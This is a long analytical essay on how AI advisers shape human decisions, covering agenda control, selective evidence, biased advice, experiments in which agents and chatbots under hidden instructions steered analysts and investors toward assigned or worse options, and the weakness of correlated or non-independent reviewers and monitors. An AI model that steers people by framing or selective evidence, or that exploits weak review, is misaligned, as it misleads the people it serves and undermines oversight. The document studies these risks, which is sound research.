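If a second adviser also submits a proposal and the reviewer can choose either, advisers who want to win will keep moving closer to 0, because a draft at −3 loses to one at −2, which loses to one at 1. Romer and Rosenthal use this kind of competition as their benchmark, in which two candidates for office both end up offering what the median voter wants. The competition works only if the advisers want to win, or at least want different outcomes. If both prefer the lowest budget they can get and neither minds whose draft the reviewer picks, both can stay at −4 and the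 reviewer gains nothing. Two drafts from the same AI model might also be close together simply because the same habits produced both.

A right to amend is even more powerful, since the reviewer can cross out −3 and write 0. But this requires knowing where 0 is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know, but a reviewer who has learned about flood projects mainly from the draft may not. The right to amend then adds little to the right to refuse. The amount of interaction matters for the same reason. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) separates arrangements in which a person trivially monitors a system, takes a single final action (as in the referendum), or is involved throughout.

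With several voters, the order of the questions can decide the result. Suppose a board of three members must choose one of three projects to fund. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the board votes first on B against C and then on the winner against A, it funds A. If it starts with A against C, it funds B, and if it starts with A against B, it funds C. Whoever drafts the agenda therefore picks the project, if members vote sincerely in each round. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes research in which strategic voting greatly weakens this power, but argues that more of it survives under the kinds of agenda that legislatures and committees actually use.

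A model that sorts applications influences which ones people consider first, even if it proposes no decision. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision after a system has determined what deserves attention and what comes first. The article includes no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows how large such effects could be.

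Filtering has the most obvious effect. If the model chose its shortlist of 20 files on grounds unrelated to what the board values, the board's favourite of the 300 would make the list only about 7% of the time. A sensible filter does much better, but the board can't tell how much better from the 20 files it sees.

Ranking matters because people rarely read everything. Suppose board members go down a ranked list of applications, judge each one for themselves, and fund the first that is good enough. If half of all applications are good enough, the top one gets the money with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/8. Moving from third place to first makes an application four times as likely to succeed, even though nobody on the board trusts the ranking.

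Defaults can give an adviser more influence than Romer and Rosenthal's setter has, because in their model the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it. If the foundation adopts a rule that a draft takes effect unless someone objects by Friday, the draft becomes the fallback. A proposal at −3 can then replace a current budget at 1 because the reviewer was too busy to object, even though the reviewer preferred the current budget. A softer kind of default exists wherever reviewers must write a memo to disagree with the model but can agree without explanation. The law professor Thomas Smith has written about institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), deferring to a machine that gives better advice is often rational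 each time, but doing so throughout a career may erode the judgment that human control depends on.

### Choosing the evidence

A reviewer can confirm that every factual statement in a draft is true without checking which facts the model chose to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can influence a decision, using the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but chooses what to investigate. The judge knows this, understands the prosecutor's motives, and draws the correct inferences from the evidence, but the prosecutor can still obtain twice as many convictions as a full investigation would produce.

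Suppose that 30 of every 100 applications to the foundation are sound, and that the board funds any application it thinks at least 50% likely to be sound. With no further information it funds none, since 30% is too low. With a perfect test it funds the 30 sound ones. An adviser who wants as many approvals as possible picks a weaker test, which all 30 sound applications and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass. Requiring a letter of support from the local authority might work like this. Half of the 60 that pass are sound, so the board is 50% confident in each and funds them all. It correctly concludes that the 40 that fail are all unsound.

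The limit of 60 exists because a test can raise or lower a rational board's confidence in an individual application, but the average over all applications must stay at 30%. If a share q of applications ends up at 50% confidence and the rest at zero, then 0.5q = 0.3, so q is 0.6. More generally, if the board starts with confidence p and requires confidence t to approve, the adviser can get at most a share p/t of the applications approved. A board that required 75% confidence would fund at most 40 in 100, and one that required 90% would fund at most 33. An adviser of this kind must therefore choose more informative tests when the board's standard is stricter.

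The board makes no more correct decisions with the weak test than it would by funding no applications. If it funded none, it would be right about the 70 unsound ones. With the test, it correctly funds 30 sound applications and rejects 40 unsound ones, which is also 70 correct decisions. Only the adviser benefits from the test, even though every report was true and the board drew the correct conclusion from each.

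This result assumes that the adviser chooses the test before seeing the outcome and reports the outcome whatever it is. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) notes that this gives the adviser more power to commit than other models of communication do, though the same outcomes arise if the adviser publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to disclose. A foundation that applies one fixed checklist to all 300 applications comes fairly close to the original assumption, but a model that decides afresh which figures to mention from each file does not. The board then has another reason for doubt, because it can't tell whether a missing figure was unavailable, irrelevant or inconvenient.

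In review, checking a draft's statements is a separate job from choosing its tests. A reviewer who only checks the statements would approve every report in the example. Requesting a second test, such as a site visit that catches most unsound projects, would change what the board believes and therefore what it funds.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An adviser's forecast can change the facts about a project, which so far have stayed the same whatever the adviser wrote. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied prediction systems whose use changes the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that estimates a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

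Suppose the foundation's model forecasts the chance that a project will finish on time, and other donors read the forecast before deciding whether to contribute. Let the true chance be 0.3 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. A forecast of 0.3 brings in some donors and raises the true chance to 0.45. Staff see that the forecast was too low and retrain the model, which now forecasts 0.45 and so raises the true chance to 0.525. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 0.6, where it equals the true chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, meaning that the model best fits the data that its own use produces. They prove that, for a suitably well-behaved measure of error, repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. In this example, each extra point of forecast must add less than one point to the true chance.

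If people react more sharply to a forecast, more than one forecast can turn out to be accurate. Suppose donors contribute only when the forecast is at least 0.5, and the project has an 80% chance of success with their money and a 20% chance without it. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 would both be accurate, with the same expected squared error. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would find nothing wrong with either, but the project's chance of success is 60 percentage points higher if the model publishes 0.8. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's example of the patient whose despair fulfilled the prediction that caused it.

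When a board declines every project that an AI model predicts will fail, it never finds out how those projects would have gone. Its records then contain outcomes only for projects the model rated favorably, so retraining the model on them does little to correct predictions that were too low for the rest.

This model fits AI more closely than the others do, since Perdomo and colleagues had machine learning in mind. A forecast can change its own outcome only if people act on it and their actions affect what it predicts. A forecast that nobody reads therefore has no such effect, nor does a forecast of something like the weather.

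### When the reader knows the adviser's interests

However, people tend to discount advice from someone with an interest in the result. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how far this protects them when making a statement does not in itself leave the adviser worse off and the reader cannot verify it.

Suppose the right size for a grant is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser wants the board to pay $100,000 more than the right amount, and the board knows this. The board therefore can't rely on exact figures from the adviser. If it believed them, the adviser would add $100,000 to each, the board would learn to subtract it, and the adviser would add more. The adviser can credibly report only whether the right amount is below or above $300,000, and the board responds by paying the average for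 that range, $150,000 or $650,000.

The dividing line is set so that the adviser has no reason to lie. If the right amount is $300,000, the adviser would like $400,000, which is halfway between the two possible payments, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the smaller payment when the right amount is below the line and the larger one when it is above. With a bias of only $20,000, the adviser could credibly distinguish five ranges. With a bias of $250,000 or more, no message is credible and the board pays $500,000 whatever the adviser reports, so D is zero even though nobody has reviewed or withheld anything.

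This is the best theoretical support for the view that a confined model has little power, but the board escapes the adviser's influence only by ignoring what the adviser knows. This protection also covers only claims that the board must take on trust. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is as suspicious as Crawford and Sobel's reader, but still convicts 60% of defendants because the evidence is real. A reviewer who verifies a model's statements may therefore make the model's choice of evidence more influential, since the board can now believe what it reads.

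Above all, the board has to know about the bias and roughly how large it is. People can usually guess what a salesman wants, but a language model's leanings are much harder to guess because they may differ from one subject to the next and may be unknown even to its developer.

### Advice from a model without goals

Most of these models describe an adviser who wants something. Karnofsky's tool has no aims and so no reason to trick anyone, which means that some of the models' results don't apply to it, though others still do.

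An adviser has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, when the board follows its recommendation because the board knows less. The formula for this, (1 − E)e, is the probability that the adviser is informed and the board is not, and it doesn't depend on what the adviser wants. Preferences enter through α, the probability that the adviser and the board favour the same option. α can be less than 1 even if the adviser has no interest in the outcome. For example, a model that rates fluently written applications a little too highly will sometimes favour a different application from the board. Only the theory's account of initiative requires an adviser that responds to incentives.

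Agenda control can also influence a decision without intent. A reviewer facing a fallback at 4 accepts −3 regardless of who proposed it or why, and an application listed third is at a disadvantage because of its position even if the list is alphabetical. Intent does affect how far the proposal goes. A setter who knows the reviewer's preferences and wants the lowest budget will propose −4, whereas a model with no such aim might just as easily propose 0.

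Choosing the evidence that has the greatest effect depends more on having a purpose. The test in the earlier example passes exactly 30 unsound applications. If it passed 31, the board would be only 49% confident in the applications that passed and would fund none. A model that picks its tests carelessly is unlikely to find the most effective one, and may well reduce its own influence. But training could select effective tests without the model having a goal or planning anything. If developers trained a model on whether boards approved its drafts, training would favour whichever tests led to approval.

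Performative effects need no intent at all, only readers who act on the forecast.

Crawford and Sobel's result depends the most on strategy, but the objection that a model has no goals strengthens the case that it has influence. In their analysis, messages become vague because the adviser would exploit a reader who believed exact figures. A model without goals gives a board no reason for that suspicion, so its figures keep their influence even if it always overstates the right grant by $100,000. A board that knows about the error can subtract $100,000 and recover the exact amount, which makes the advice more useful. A board that doesn't know whether the model overstates or understates, and thinks both equally likely, has no reason to adjust the figure, so it pays the wrong amount every time.

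A model can also serve someone else's goals. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which hidden instructions, rather than any aim of the model's own, determined which option the AI agent favoured. That option was assigned at random, and professional analysts went with it 86% of the time. Foss cautions that the instructions deliberately amplified the agent's preferences, so the figure does not show how often experts defer in general. He concludes more narrowly that an agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision". The strategic adviser described in the economic models can be whoever writes a model's instructions, or an applicant who has learned what kind of proposal the model favours.

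Even without such instructions, a model tends to make the same choices repeatedly. Heil reports that Foss cites supplementary simulations in which an unmodified agent chose the same combination of analytical approaches in 91% of 123 runs. Foss worries that three departments in an organisation could recommend the same investment after consulting the same system, and that management would mistake their agreement for three separate assessments. The same could happen among foundations. If fifty of them use the same model, and it slightly favours dams over warning systems, each board might see only a reasonable recommendation, while funding across the field shifts from warning systems to dams.

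## How often people follow AI advice

The trial behind the 86% figure is close to the kind of experiment needed to measure decision power (D). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, and used coin flips to decide what an AI agent would recommend. Anthropic, which makes the agent, published the results in October 2026.

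### The judgment-calls trial

Each participant played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Farms chose whether to join the service, so those that joined may have already differed from the rest, and the analyst had to estimate how much of any productivity gap the service had caused. The analyst then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the cooperative's threshold at a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent that could write and run the analysis.

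The estimate depended on four analytical decisions, and the recommendation itself was a fifth decision. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options for the first four, and a competent analyst could defend either option in each case. The analyst could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. The analyst could adjust for existing differences between farms or compare how much the two groups had changed over time (difference-in-differences). The assessment could cover the full membership or only the enrolled farms, and it could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

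A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each participant and decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

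On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. To turn this into D, let *a* be the share of participants who chose option A when the agent favoured A, and *b* the share who chose A when it favoured B. If the two groups are the same size, the share who went with the agent is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*:

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 0.86, so D = *a* − *b* = 0.72

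This matches the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). If the agent never provoked anyone into doing the opposite, its coin flip determined 72 of every 100 decisions. The other 28 would have come out the same either way, and 14 of them happened to match the agent, for a total of 86 matches. The calculation works because a coin flip doesn't depend on the merits of a case, whereas the judgment of a model reading the files would.

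Participants who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to KIberblick, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. The agent had stated its preference first on 77% of decisions, so the 53-point estimate probably comes from a minority of cases. It is still the hardest result to dismiss, since these participants gave up an opinion they already held for one chosen by coin flip.

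The agent had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favoured extending it than when it favoured ending it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers had also planned to measure whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 percentage points and was also not significant (p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, neither result rules out a fairly large effect.

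The analysts did not fully control the recommendation. They based it largely on how an estimate compared with the cooperative's threshold, and that estimate depended on four choices that the agent had already influenced. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent had taken on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Even an agent with no opinion about the service could probably have affected what happened to it. Similarly, a model at the foundation that decides how to measure the benefits of a flood-warning system may be able to influence whether the system is funded without recommending it.

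### What the analysts said afterwards

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants mostly remembered what they had decided. Over half also saw the recommendation as more their own work than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

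Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Research without AI has found similar gaps between reported and actual influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

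The trial doesn't show whether the agent persuaded participants or they just went along with it. A person might repeat the agent's argument because it convinced them, or because they needed a reason afterwards and it was available. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. That looks more like deference, though they may have been convinced without saying so.

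IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 would reveal only large differences between such groups, so this is weak evidence that experience doesn't help. Still, it is a reason not to assume that expert reviewers are protected.

### From an agent to a confined model

The trial measured how far an agent could sway people when hidden instructions gave it a definite opinion. In ordinary use, an agent might have weaker preferences or present both options, although without instructions the agent still tended to make the same choices from run to run. The trial also had only one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. People with long experience of working with farms might have held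 firmer views about how to measure a harvest.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting an analysis after seeing results, so registering late offers less protection. The delay is unlikely to have produced the 72-point effect, but it matters more for the borderline 17-point one.

The most important limitation for the argument about confinement is that the agent could run code. Such an agent can finish its preferred analysis before anyone objects, and choosing the other option then means asking for more work. A confined model would have given analysts code to run themselves, or only advice, and handling each step might have led some of them to reconsider. The trial had no comparison group using a confined model, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.72 depended on the agent being able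 to run code.

However, the agent seems to have needed only text for much of its influence, and a confined model can use the same methods in a draft. The agent usually spoke first, argued for one option, and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

In a real cooperative, a board would also have read the analysts' reports and voted. Suppose that on some question the board sees only which option the analyst chose. The model's decision power over the board is then its power over the analyst multiplied by the analyst's power over the board. If D is 0.72 between model and analyst and a hypothetical 0.5 between analyst and board, it is 0.36 overall. A second decision-maker reduces a model's power only to the extent that they are willing to depart from the first one's choice.

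### A chatbot that could only talk

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested something much closer to a confined model. Their experiment at the University of Bayreuth used a chatbot based on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini that could only exchange messages with investors. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index and differed only in their fees.

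Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For someone who invests *x* units at a time, the final value is proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with A and to (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with B. These are equal when *x* is about 67, so A is better for smaller amounts and B for larger ones. The index's performance multiplies both figures equally, so it doesn't affect which fund is better. This decision had a right answer, unlike the cooperative's decisions, but few people would see it at a glance.

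The researchers randomly instructed the chatbot to promote either the better or the worse of the two funds for that investor. In a second version, they presented the chatbot as belonging to the investor's bank and disclosed that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. In a third, a human participant on commission gave the advice. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

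| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.53 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.55 |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.31 |

The chatbots' decision power was above 0.5 even though they had no execution access, so a chatbot's inability to act does not bring D close to zero. The gap between this figure and the analysts' 0.72 cannot be attributed to confinement, because the tasks, the people and the AI models all differed.

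Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Crawford and Sobel's theory makes this less surprising, because in it readers protect themselves by correcting for a bias they know. Investors learned that the bank had a stake, but not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they had nothing specific to correct for. They could still have become warier of the chatbot in general, but on average they did not. Human advisers had less influence than the chatbot, though investors knew about their commissions too. This gap was smaller but still present when the researchers recruited people who worked as financial advisers.

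Investors resisted bad advice somewhat better than the table first suggests. Without advice, 36.3% would have chosen the worse fund. Good advice in effect corrected about 65% of them, while bad advice misled about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly. The difference presumably comes from people who had worked out some or all of the fees themselves.

The stakes were small (investors were paid £4.46 in total on average), and the investors were members of the public with no reviewer to help them. A foundation spending $40 million would try harder. But the case for confined models is supposed to be strongest where an output has one right answer, and everyone in this experiment could see both funds' fees. A short calculation would have shown that the advice was bad, but most people who received it either didn't do the calculation or didn't trust the result.

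### Automation bias in radiology

Researchers studied *automation bias* long before chatbots gave financial advice. The term covers both accepting a machine's output without enough checking and missing what the machine does not flag. Radiology is a good field for studying it because researchers can compare readings with later biopsy results.

Requarth describes an early experiment with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty professionals read cases with and without it, and the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they had its help. This was probably because the software often failed to mark those cancers and the readers took the missing mark as reassurance. Six people is a small group, but the result suggests that adding a second check can make the first less effective.

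In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% and 46% correctly.

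Experience therefore helped protect radiologists against wrong suggestions, but it did not reliably protect the analysts in their trial. Radiologists who have read thousands of mammograms can see when a suggestion doesn't fit the image, while an analyst choosing between two defensible ways of weighting farms has no image to check the advice against. The analysts' trial was also small, so it might have missed a benefit from experience. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

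### Good advice that people ignore

People also have a long record of ignoring machines that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

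In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, although they overlapped. There is also evidence of radiologists relying too much on machines.

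People sometimes never consider the advice available to them. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) report that a large German brokerage offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 customers. Roughly 5% accepted the offer, and those who did hardly followed the advice. The Bayreuth investors, by contrast, had to send their adviser at least one message. Experiments that give everyone advice probably overstate how much it would influence people who are free to ignore it.

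People can also rely on an AI system selectively. Bono (2025) ran a randomised trial at Microsoft with security analysts who sorted suspicious user-reported emails. Analysts with an AI agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate by his measure than those of the control group, and he found that they did not tend to rubber-stamp the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious. They spent 53% more time on the malicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft and the agent was a Microsoft product, so the result needs confirmation from elsewhere. It is still plausible, because an analyst can open a suspicious email and check where its links lead. The agent also ordered the queue, which contributed to the efficiency gain, so part of its influence came before the analysts considered any verdict.

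People seem to rely on a machine most when they have no view yet, which is often why they asked it. That would help explain why these findings differ. The forecasters and radiologists who gave machines too little weight mostly had their own estimates to defend, while most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had not taken a side when the agent gave its advice, and the investors faced an unfamiliar problem. This can't be the whole explanation, since 60% of the analysts who did have a view gave it up when the agent's advice contradicted it.

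The form of the advice may also matter, because language models give reasons and can respond to a particular reader's doubts, while a statistical forecast is only a number. Greubel and colleagues compared the chats and found that the chatbots and human advisers made similar kinds of argument and gave clear recommendations about equally often. Differences in persuasiveness, as rated by an AI, accounted for a good part of the chatbots' advantage, though the researchers treat this finding as tentative. If it is right, the older evidence that people distrust algorithms is a poor guide to how a board will treat a well-written draft.

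### A million and a half conversations

Outside experiments, most people never receive randomly chosen advice, so researchers look for signs of excessive deference in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude models classified the conversations, and in a validation set over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

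Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. In some of the relationship and lifestyle conversations, people asked what to say to a partner, apparently sent the AI's words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

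Evidence that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers consider this figure a lower bound, because people who regret following advice have little reason to return and tell the chatbot. A few users sent messages the AI had drafted and later said the words were not their own. Users gave more positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their control, so satisfaction is weak evidence that a person has kept control.

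These low rates are consistent with the 86% because the two studies measured different things. A record of conversations can't show what a user would have done if the assistant had recommended the opposite, so it can't be used to measure D. The conversation study's first filter was also designed to remove purely technical work. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were satisfied, confident and doing statistical work, so a study of this kind would probably have found nothing wrong with their conversations.

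### Whether following good advice gives up power

People who used the agent in Anthropic's trial seem to have produced much better work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large, and an analyst who refused the agent's help to stay independent might well have served the cooperative worse.

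Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. On their definition, it disempowers people if it leads them to hold false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own, or act against their values. They compare deference to losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation, which they would not count as a loss of power. A driver with satellite navigation still chooses the destination and is more likely to reach it.

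On the Bayreuth figures, a chatbot that promoted the better fund a share *p* of the time would lead *p* × 87.2% + (1 − *p*) × 34.4% of investors to choose correctly. This exceeds the 63.7% who chose correctly without advice once *p* is above about 0.55. When the researchers simply asked the same AI model for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. If it had been as persuasive with that instruction as with the others, about 87% of investors would have chosen correctly. Following a chatbot like that is sensible, because people who decide alone are more likely to choose the worse fund.

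But D would be the same 0.53 whether the chatbot promoted the better fund 99% of the time or 1%, because D measures what would happen if the advice changed. Investors who gained from good advice were also vulnerable to bad advice from the same source, and whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions could decide which they received. So deference transfers power even when it is justified. The transfer may be worth making, as following a good doctor usually is, but the outcome then depends on the adviser staying good.

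How much that dependence matters depends on whether people would notice if the advice changed and stop following it. The experienced radiologists noticed some of the wrong suggestions, and Bono's security analysts apparently did not follow theirs blindly. Someone who follows good advice and would reject most bad advice has kept a good deal of control, even if they agree with the machine every day. The Bayreuth investors had kept less, since nearly two thirds of those who received bad advice ended up with the worse fund.

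Judgment calls are different because no later result shows that the advice was bad. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that standard, the agent in Anthropic's trial mostly persuaded its users, since it made an honest case. But they could inspect only the reasons it gave, and it rarely gave opposing ones.

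The agent's good record with code was no reason to follow its choices on these questions, because those choices were made by coin flip. Participants could not have known this, and their behaviour was also reasonable in that an analyst may see little point in spending twenty minutes choosing between two defensible options. However, the analysts could easily have decided what to measure and left the agent to write the analysis. In the trial, a coin flip usually settled whether to count every farm equally or to favour the big producers. That choice is partly about whose interests the cooperative should serve, and its members might have had strong views on it.

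## What makes a review independent

A reviewer could have protected the farming cooperative from the agent's coin flips only if the reviewer's views on the four questions did not come from the agent or from a report it had helped write. *Independent review* means a check whose information, methods, errors and interests do not come from the model or from those who gain by approval. A review can be independent in some of these respects but not others, and organisations that call a reviewer independent rarely specify which they mean.

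### Information, method, errors and interests

Suppose the draft on the flood-warning system states that 9,000 people live in the flood zone. The model took this figure from the application, and the true number is 900. The foundation pays a retired hydrologist a flat fee to check the draft. She gains nothing from approval, so her interests are independent. But everything she knows about the town comes from the draft. She can confirm that the model multiplied correctly, and will then probably approve the draft.

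To have independent information, she needs a source that neither the model nor the applicant supplied, such as the census. Sending her the whole application would help a little, since she might notice something the draft left out, but the application contains the same figure of 9,000. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors had a similar problem in the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's written reasoning.

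A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is a good example of what outside information adds. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

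A reviewer with new information can still repeat a mistake by using the same method. Suppose the hydrologist corrects the number of residents from the census and reruns the model's calculation, which multiplies that number by the damage a warning usually prevents per resident. The calculation assumes that the warnings arrive. Somebody who visited a few residents instead might discover that half the valley has no mobile signal.

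Method can matter a great deal even when everyone has the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, recall a well-known project in which 29 research teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. A reviewer who checked one team's work by repeating its steps would have had no sign that other competent teams disagreed. (When two sound methods disagree, the reviewer has not found an error. She has found a judgment call, which the board may want to make itself.)

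A reviewer that uses different information and methods can still make the same errors as the model it reviews. The foundation could ask a second AI model to consult the census and estimate the benefits in its own way. If both models learned from the same textbooks, they might make the same mistake about how fast this kind of river rises, and the second would approve the first one's warning times.

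The foundation's programme officer might do better on all of this. She has visited the town, has her own way of judging projects and tends to catch mistakes that the model makes. But if her annual appraisal depends on how many grants she completes by December, she has a reason to keep quiet about any faults she finds. A reviewer's information, method and errors determine whether they can find a fault, while their interests mostly determine whether they report it, though a reviewer who would rather not find one may also look less hard.

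### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious way to make up for the weaknesses of the first. How much it helps depends on whether their errors are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose each reviewer passes a share *m* of faulty drafts, and a draft goes to the board only if both pass it. Then

P(both miss a fault) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

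where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The formula follows from the definition of correlation: m(1 − m) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m, and ρ times that variance is the amount by which joint misses exceed m².

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the first would pass 100 out of 1,000 faulty drafts. The second would reduce that to 10 if their errors were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 55 if ρ were 0.5. In the latter case, the second reviewer catches 90% of all faults but only 45% of those the first missed, so a reviewer's individual record is a poor guide to how much they add to another's review.

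Errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never meet. Suppose that 90% of faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 2% of those, while the other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 82% of those. Each reviewer then misses 10% of faults overall. For any given fault, whether one reviewer misses it doesn't affect the chance that the other does. Yet both miss 6.76% of all faults, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.64, because they usually both miss the hard ones.

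The classic test of assumed independence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate people write several programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. The case for this was strongest if the programs failed independently, because the chance of them failing together would then be the product of their failure rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

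Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

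The experiment showed that people who work separately and have no contact can still make correlated errors, so anyone who multiplies two reviewers' miss rates needs evidence that their errors are independent. The programmers were students who all worked on one problem, so the tenfold excess is not a general rule. The experiment also did not show that extra versions are useless.

### AI models as reviewers

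Asking a second AI model to check the first is inexpensive, and the second model may come from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Errors were more alike if the models shared a developer or a basic design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

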